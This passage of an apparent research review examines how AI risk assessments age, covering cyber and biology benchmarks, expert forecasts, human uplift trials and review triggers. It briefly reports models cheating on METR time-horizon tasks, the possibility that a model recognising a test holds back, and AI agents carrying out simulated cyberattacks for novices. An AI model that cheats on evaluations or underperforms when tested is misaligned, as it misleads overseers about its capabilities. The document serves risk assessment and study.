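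The difference matters because the estimated risk in the human ransomware model responds much more strongly to BountyBench than to Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five tasks they chose from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty, or that its more realistic tasks may have given the experts more information about real attacks. Either way, a model could move from the middle to the top of Cybench without a comparable rise in estimated risk.

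A reader can update the ransomware estimate by setting its two inputs separately. With Cybench at Randsubware and BountyBench still at LibreChat, the estimate lies between the published totals for state-of-the-art and saturated AI. It is probably too low for Mythos Preview, since the BountyBench input comes from a model released a year earlier. Using the saturated total would assume a BountyBench result that nobody has shown. The estimate is therefore best given as a range, and testing Mythos Preview on BountyBench would narrow it more than any further work with Cybench.

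### More indicators or a direct question

After Mythos Preview appeared, a reader of the SaferAI work asked in an online discussion whether experts needed the benchmarks. The reader suspected that the scores were of little use for predicting Mythos Preview's effects, and suggested that researchers could instead describe everything a new model can do and ask experts how much damage it would cause in a year.

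SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that separate estimates show where the risk comes from. To support breaking questions down, they cited a textbook that refers to three older studies. They admitted that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit, and that using only two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach.

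The reader was not persuaded, arguing that experts who agree on every detail but disagree about the total must disagree about how the details fit together, and that SaferAI's researchers had made that choice for them in their models. An expert who estimates the total directly can also allow for links between factors that the models treat as independent, such as heavy losses pushing companies to improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. But they doubted that direct estimates would do better, because experts might each have a different scenario in mind.

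The two methods also become outdated in different ways. Researchers can ask experts directly about Mythos Preview or any later model, however capable, but they would have to ask again for each new model. An estimate for a benchmark task can cover any number of models until one of them exceeds the hardest task.

SaferAI's researchers hoped to use both methods and correct the detailed models with the direct estimates, but they had not yet had the time or money to hire enough experts. They were working on adding attacks on simulated networks, records of how AI models behave during tests, and reports of real incidents. Simulated networks would raise the top capability level in the risk models for a while. Incident reports could be more valuable because they would let the researchers check whether the predicted losses occur. The researchers also planned to publish all nine completed risk models.

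### A virology threshold that AI had already reached

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found that the reference level in one of its risk estimates was out of date before it published the estimate. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

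The median expert put this chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made the comparison, and the results indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

The timing forecast was wrong by at least five years, which greatly changes the cumulative risk even if both annual risk estimates are correct. The chance of at least one such epidemic in six years is about 1.8% at 0.3% a year and about 8.7% at 1.5% a year. Somebody who accepted the experts' dates would have used the lower figure for a period in which the experts' conditional estimate implied the higher one.

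The experts' conditional estimate of 1.5% applies to 2025 only if they would have given the same estimate after learning when the condition came true. An expert who imagined AI matching top virologists in the 2030s may also have imagined AI that could plan a long project by itself, along with cheaper laboratory equipment. o3 arrived in 2025 without all of that, so 1.5% may have been too high for it.

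An expert might also lose faith in the test. Someone who was sure that only a very dangerous AI could match the virologists, and then saw an ordinary commercial model do it, could reasonably decide either that the test measured less or that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. The result doesn't show which is right, so the institute would have to ask the experts again.

The conditional estimate held up better than the predicted date. It is still the best summary of what these experts believed about AI at that level, and the early result gave governments a reason to act on it sooner. The experts also thought that action could reduce the risk, and their median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original figure, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

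### A year-end forecast nearly reached in May

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record for this measure, called the time horizon, was then 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly more than double the earlier record and close to the median forecasts for the end of December.

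Anyone who answered before 8 May could not have used that figure, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier. The survey's reference level lasted a few weeks at most.

A forecaster's median is the value they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall below. A record can't fall unless METR revises its measurements, so a result close to the median in May ruled out nearly all of the lower half of the forecast. The median was no longer a sensible prediction for December, though the final result might still be near it.

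How to correct the forecast depends on why the panel chose it. The medians implied roughly one doubling between the survey and the end of the year. If the panel expected steady progress but started from an old record, doubling the new record would give a little over six hours. If the panel had already allowed for one big jump, Mythos Preview may have been that jump, and the rest of the year might add much less.

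Unlike the biorisk study, this forecast included no estimate of the harm that AI would cause at a given time horizon. After the new result, nothing in the forecast could be applied to a more capable model except any reasons the forecasters had given for the growth they expected.

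## Controlled trials tied to the models of one period

A human uplift trial directly measures how much a person gains from using AI, which benchmark scores and expert estimates do not. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group access to AI, and set both the same tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

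Researchers running a controlled trial fix the reference level in two ways. They choose the models for one group, which sets the capability being tested, and the tools left to the control group, which sets the alternative. The measured uplift can therefore be small because the AI is weak or because the control group's tools are good. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials. One pointed out that a control group always has some technology. Programmers had code-completion software before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures its advantage over the older software.

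### 153 novices in a laboratory

From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five biology tasks that together model the making of a virus. None of the organisms or materials were dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory.

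Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. The 76 people in the control group had search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. Neither group could ask other people for help online.

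The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. AI apparently helped people start and get further, though very few in either group finished.

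After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

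### What the null result can rule out

A trial can fail to find a significant difference because there is no difference or because the trial is too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

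The trial is better evidence against very large effects, since the top of the interval, 2.62, suggests that these models did not triple novices' chances on a typical task. Hong and colleagues chose this statistical model after the trial, so it calls for some caution, but the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar combined estimates.

That limit applies to people with about four hours of training in using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models frequently gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial's result can therefore become outdated as people get better at using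 AI, even if the model stays the same.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, none of which the trial required.

By then, o3 had apparently reached the virology threshold from the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The experts in that study had linked the threshold to a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, yet novices with access to o3 showed no comparable improvement in the laboratory. This is some reason to think the virology test measured less than the experts assumed. It isn't decisive, because their estimate covered everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists who could make better use of AI than novices.

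### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more from models of the same period when they worked on biology problems at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The participants were all novices in biology, 10 without a science background and 47 with scientific and programming experience.

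AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

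Both trials included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although their participants and methods differed in many ways. AI from mid-2025 more than tripled accuracy in one trial but had no clear effect on completing the main sequence in the other. An uplift figure should therefore be reported with the task as well as the model and date.

In the computer trial, the AI group did no better than the control group on a long virology problem for which both groups received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search for information, which AI does well. Some of the AI group's gain elsewhere in the trial may therefore have come from help with searching.

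### Cyberattacks with the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a similar trial on cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants included novices and more technical people, but the study concerned attackers below the level of expert offensive researchers. Half had access to AI. The models tested included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

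Participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether they completed them. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so completion rates for those attacks were a poor measure of how much AI helped. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

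Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

Half of the AI group met refusals, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of the group, had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured what people could get from models with safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues had turned the safety classifiers off.

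RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents used Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. They solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding. Human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

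This second study didn't measure human uplift. It also changed both the models and how they were used, so it can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting them act directly instead of advising a person in a chat. In one case, a model built on progress another model had already made in the target system, which saved time and money. These limitations call for caution about the exact times and costs, but they hardly affect the main finding. A person without cyber expertise could now complete attacks that people using the chatbots of 2025 had failed to complete, at least against unpatched systems that nobody was actively defending.

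### When the control group's software contains AI

AI is much harder to withhold from a control group than an experimental drug is, because a participant can open a chatbot in another window or see an AI answer at the top of a search page. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

More widespread use of AI in the control group would hide part of the effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and succeeds at the 20% rate, 12.5% of the whole control group will succeed, and the measured uplift will fall from a factor of 2 to 1.6.

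Researchers can enforce a ban on AI in the control group more strictly, but this makes the comparison more artificial. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries on the network and on participants' laptops, while Zhang and colleagues told participants to avoid them by using Google's "Web" tab. Both control groups therefore searched in a way that most people no longer do by default. As more ordinary programs include AI, researchers will have to disable more of a normal computer's software to create a group without it. Such a group is a reasonable no-AI baseline, but it doesn't represent people who lack only the model being tested.

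Allowing the control group to use ordinary software, including its AI features, solves that problem, but the baseline then shifts as the software changes. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this gradual shift a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three groups (no AI, ordinary software and the new model) would measure both the total effect of AI and what the new model adds to ordinary software. It would also cost more, because at the roughly 75 people per group that Hong and colleagues planned for, a third group would raise the total from about 150 to 225.

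The AI group's tools can change too. Participants in the laboratory trial received GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The comparison between groups stays fair if everyone in the AI group gets a new model at the same time, but the result then describes a changing set of models. Unannounced updates are worse because the researchers may not know about them. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name stayed the same. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version for the whole trial.

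### From release to publication to citation

The two RAND and laboratory trials on human participants used some of the same models but appeared three months apart:

| | Laboratory trial | Cyber trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | June–August 2025 | September 2025–January 2026 |
| Publication | 18 February 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Delay after the trial ended | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Age of o3 at publication | About 10 months | About 13 months |
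| Age of GPT-5 at publication | About 6 months | Nearly 10 months |

Some delay is unavoidable because researchers have to recruit participants, run the sessions, check the results and have the report reviewed. Even so, the cyber trial's reference level was out of date before most readers could see the findings. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a month after the trial ended and three months before RAND published. The follow-up with agents needed no participants, and RAND published it about two months after April 2026, the date given for the AI capabilities it describes.

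The gap grows when other authors cite the result. An early example is a RAND exercise in which people played attackers planning a biological attack. The abstract of RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), limits the finding to "the existing generation of large language models", which had not measurably changed the risk.

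A US government commission on biotechnology reached a similar conclusion in January 2024 and began it with the words "At this time". That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cited the commission to support a claim about "current, publicly available" models. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presented the commission's conclusion as one about AI models "as of late 2024" and listed among its sources a 2023 RAND publication, which cannot contain tests of models released in late 2024.

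The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, found that language models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons. The older evidence therefore couldn't establish the later claim, though the claim might still have been true.

A paper can preserve the date of a finding it cites in a few words. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (also August 2025) reported that the literature available "at the time" of an earlier review didn't support a significant increase in biological risk. It then contrasted that review with a study that found more recent models could give significant guidance.

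### Are trials outdated on arrival?

The RAND example strongly supports critics of uplift trials. A government that assumed the May 2026 report described the AI available that month would have badly underestimated what a novice could do. The researchers couldn't simply have added a newer model before publication, because testing it in the same way would have required new participants. A finding of little or no uplift is also more likely to become outdated than a finding of substantial uplift, because more capable AI may provide help that an earlier model couldn't, but is less likely to lose the ability to provide help that the earlier model gave.

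Trials are still worth running, because cheaper methods can be wrong about what people will achieve. Before the laboratory trial, pilot simulations and expert forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate on the core tasks. Benchmarks of the time would not have exposed that mistake, since the models were already doing well on them. Watching people work also revealed failures that a model's test score would not show, such as not asking useful questions or not recognising a wrong answer.

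A trial can also make later benchmark results easier to interpret. Researchers could run the benchmark and the trial with the same model, then use the results to estimate its successor's uplift from the successor's benchmark score. But one trial provides only one data point, so it can't show whether doubling a benchmark score would double the uplift, barely change it or help people past an obstacle that had stopped them before.

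Researchers could get a second point by randomly assigning some participants to an older model and others to a newer one. The laboratory trial couldn't make that comparison because participants chose freely among the models. If users of one model had done better, the cause might have been the model or the kind of people who preferred it. Repeating a randomized comparison as capabilities advance would be expensive, but it would connect the benchmarks much more firmly to human performance.

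The human results can also remain useful after the models used in the trial are out of date. Sperisen and colleagues could tell that their agents' success was important because they already knew how people had done on the same challenges. Keeping those challenges and results allowed a new comparison for less than $20 in AI costs. This approach works well for cyber tasks that an agent can complete by itself. In a biology laboratory, a person still has to do the physical work, so testing a new model alone would show how good its advice was, but not whether a novice could follow it.

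Shorter trials could reduce the delay. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help could lead to many more successful attacks. A trial of one such step might take days instead of weeks, and more people might finish it, which would make an effect easier to detect. But it would cover only one route to harm, and finding no uplift there wouldn't rule it out on other routes, as one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned.

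## How fast the frontier moves and how often an assessment must be renewed

A delay of four to six months between a trial and its publication matters more the faster AI improves. METR, AISI and Epoch AI each repeat the same kind of measurement on successive models, and an assessor can use each series of results to estimate how quickly a reference level goes out of date.

### Task lengths that double every few months

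METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's time horizon from its results on over a hundred software tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% or 80% chance of success.

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth from the same update at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

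AISI used METR's results for an 80% success rate and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. These figures are compatible with METR's 89 days because they are based on a different success rate, period and selection of models. An assessor who quotes any of them should also state those conditions.

METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because its tasks are too short. Even below that limit, the estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the interval allows for anything from almost no progress to a 13-fold increase. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 hours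 to more than 270, depending only on how cheating was treated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

AISI's own series covers cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It can't easily find out with its current tests, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

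### Index points and changes of leader

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by roughly equal steps rather than by doubling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later calculation, starting from the first reasoning models in September 2024, gives 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

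When the frontier advances 14 points a year, an eight-month-old reference level is about nine points behind it, nearly half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Progress inside a company may be faster than progress in its public models. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure includes models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks with easily verified results. Even so, an assessor who bases the reference level on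 internal models should expect it to become outdated sooner than one based on public models.

The leading model changes more often than capability changes substantially. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

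An assessment that names "the best model" will therefore often name the wrong one by the time it is published. But the index rises by only about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. Claude Fable 5, for instance, scores 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. When Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, it led by only 0.3 points. When a new model takes the lead, assessors have good reason to check the reference level but little reason to repeat the whole assessment.

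A new model can also matter because it is cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about three times as many attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

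### A formula for an ageing reference level

If a reference level is *a* months old and the measured capability doubles every *T* months, the level understates that capability by a factor of:

2^(a/T)

The table applies the formula to the doubling times above.

| Series | Doubling time | Level 3 months old | 8 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 | 6.6 | 17 |
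| METR at 80%, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 1.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| AISI cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| AISI cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Murray and colleagues dated their state of the art to October 2025, so it was eight months old in June 2026. If the length of tasks the best AI can handle doubles every four months, it had quadrupled in that time. The BountyBench half of their reference level came from o3, which was released in April 2025. That half was 14 months old by June 2026, and the same doubling time gives an increase by a factor of about 11.

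An assessor can also use the formula to choose a review interval. To keep the understatement within a factor of two, the reference level must never be older than one doubling time. If capability doubles every four months and the assessor needs two months to write and publish, each edition stays within that limit for only two months after it appears.

The doubling time is uncertain, and errors in it compound. In November 2025, an assessor relying on AISI's estimate would have expected growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year. Three months later, the revised estimate would have raised that factor to 5.9.

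Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

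A longer horizon on tests also does not mean an equal improvement in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete reliably in the company's own research grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. According to OpenAI figures reported by ixbt.com, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but from a much lower level than METR's 50% horizon suggests. OpenAI cautions that staff may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

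These findings weaken the case for using the formula to forecast what AI can do in practice. The formula is still a good warning that a reference level is old.

### Why risk doesn't grow by the same factor

A fourfold increase in measured capability does not imply a fourfold increase in risk. Suppose an attacker must complete five steps, with a 90% chance of success at each of the first four but only a 1% chance at the fifth. About 0.7% of attacks succeed. If better AI makes the first four steps certain, the success rate rises only to 1%. If a later model raises the chance of completing the fifth step to 50%, half of all attacks succeed. An assessor who saw only the first improvement would have concluded that capability had little effect on risk.

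This concern is central to how *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats biological weapons. AI has so far helped most with information and planning, while physical work and practical skill still limit what attackers can do. The paper regards those limits as temporary protection, because automated laboratories and biological design tools may weaken them. A step that can be done in several ways offers even less protection, since an attacker needs only one of them to become easier.

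Measured uplift may also stay flat or fall while general capability rises. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with experts found a 1.82-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon on software tasks was more than twice as long. The trials were small, and a model that recognises a test may hold back, so this is weak evidence of a real decline. But it does show that an assessor can't update an old uplift figure by multiplying it by the growth in time horizons.

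Better defences can lower the risk from the same AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate, using illustrative assumptions, that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide damage from cybercrime. This figure excludes any help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added damage from phishing, fraud and common malware, the total increase would fall to about $31 billion a year.

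Slow adoption can make an assessment outdated even during a pause in AI development. If criminals take six months to start using a new model, damage can keep rising for six months after capabilities stop improving.

### Review dates and the evidence cut-off

Calendar deadlines are the simplest way to limit an assessment's age. METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve published company safety policies specified how often to evaluate models. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, set an interval of three to six months for Risk Reports. Under the 30-day coverage rule added later, a report replaced after six months could be seven months old. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 3.4 over those seven months.

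Under the EU Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also update a report if they have reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The second rule matters because a serious attack or a new way around safeguards could undermine a report written the week before.

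The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of published research, deals with the same problem. Its January 2025 edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced striking test results for o3 later that month, so the chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about them without rewriting the chapters. The team also published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, before the next full edition in February 2026.

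A clear cut-off and a short update are better than a partial revision that mixes old and new evidence without labelling which is which. But if the update covers only new capabilities, readers still have to judge whether the older conclusions about risk hold for the newer models.

### Triggers based on computing power or test results

A trigger starts a new assessment when something changes, regardless of the date. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy combined a trigger with a time limit. The company had to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with efficiency gains, or after six months' worth of further training and better elicitation.

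Anthropic later used a ninefold increase in effective compute each year to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months, so the six-month rule would usually apply first. At double the rate, it would take only 3.8 months, and the compute trigger would apply first. Combining the two rules therefore shortens the interval between assessments when progress speeds up, which a fixed date can't do.

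OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies mainly on events to trigger a new assessment, including the arrival of a new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an existing one, and an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The third trigger is useful because a model can improve under the same name, and a trigger limited to new model names would miss the improvement. For example, the second version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed "Cooling Tower", a network simulation that no model had completed before.

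Test-based triggers respond more directly to danger than compute-based ones, but they work only if someone runs the tests often enough to notice a change in capability. They also stop working when models saturate the test, as happened with Cybench.

### The proposal for common thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed that companies share minimum triggers, which they call floors, though any company could adopt stricter ones. The proposal treats cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research differently because the evidence on each differs.

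For cyberattacks, the paper estimates the expected damage with AI, subtracts the expected damage without it, and adjusts the result for how widely people can use the model. It starts from worldwide damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The values for each type of attack and each form of access are the paper's own assumptions, meant to be replaced with expert estimates, incident records and independent audits of safeguards.

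The estimated added damage is proportional to the worldwide damage assumed at the start. If worldwide damage were only $100 billion, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $14 billion instead of $68 billion. Both amounts exceed the paper's comparison figure of $1 billion, which comes from Californian law, where it applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public access and treat their results for restricted access as provisional.

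The trigger doesn't depend on these damage estimates. This is one of the proposal's best features, because researchers can revise the estimates without changing the point at which a company must act. The trigger requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete AISI's simulated corporate attack, "The Last Ones", from start to finish using at most 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had done so.

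The statistical rule needs repair, however. The paper tries to prevent one lucky result from setting off the trigger by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to exceed zero. But a single success is enough to meet that requirement. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. Triggering on one success may be a sensible precaution, but it is what the rule was meant to prevent. Requiring a lower end above 1% would call for two successes in ten.

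For automated AI research, the proposed trigger is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The paper measures progress in ECI points and compares each company's latest model with an earlier one:

rate = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases

The normal rate has to come from a fixed period. If it came from recent years, a steady acceleration would raise the normal rate along with the current one, and the trigger might never apply. Using Anthropic's version of the index, Anterola and colleagues calculate a rate of about 43.6 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, compared with a normal rate of about 16.4. The ratio is 2.7, well below five.

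The proposed common threshold is a fivefold rate of progress because OpenAI's policy uses that figure. A fivefold rate for three months produces the same extra progress as Anthropic's twofold rate for a year, which is one additional year of normal progress. But the trigger depends on the rate, so a company could work at twice its earlier pace for years without setting it off, which is a serious gap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would remain far below the proposed common threshold. A second condition based on total extra progress would close the gap.

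The paper sets no working trigger for biological weapons because no available test covers the whole route to an attack, has independent support and still leaves room for models to score higher. Anterola and colleagues describe the expert estimates that a future trigger would need, particularly for the physical steps. This is more useful than a precise number with little evidence behind it, but companies will have no common minimum until a trigger is set.

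### Safety margins, projections and conditional estimates

A safety margin lets a company act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Under the EU Code, developers should include one when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They can use the ageing formula to estimate the part of the margin that covers future progress. If a company reviews its assessment every six months and needs two months to publish, the reference level can be eight months old. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it quadruples in that time, so a company worried about AI that can do eight-hour tasks should respond when a model reaches two hours. It would need a further margin for errors in the test.

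Such a margin is expensive when the threshold matters commercially. The company might restrict a harmless product for those eight months, and if progress slowed, it would have acted much too early. A small margin is reasonable for a harm the company can reverse, but the case for a large one is stronger before it releases a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them.

An assessor can instead estimate the risk at a projected future level, but that level is hard to choose. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. By the end of 2026, the projected horizon is about 18 hours if it doubles every seven months, 49 hours if it doubles every four months, and about 115 hours if it doubles every 89 days. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts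 much too conservative. Assessors should therefore calculate the risk at several future levels without assigning a date to each.

A conditional estimate needs no forecast, because an analyst can look up the risk at a new model's capability level once the model appears. But the estimate does not cover levels above the highest one the experts considered, and it does not account for changes in defences, so it still needs a review date.

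### The costs of frequent renewal

METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. It runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and several people then check suspicious results for cheating. METR can't cover every release. In August 2026, it still hadn't published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April.

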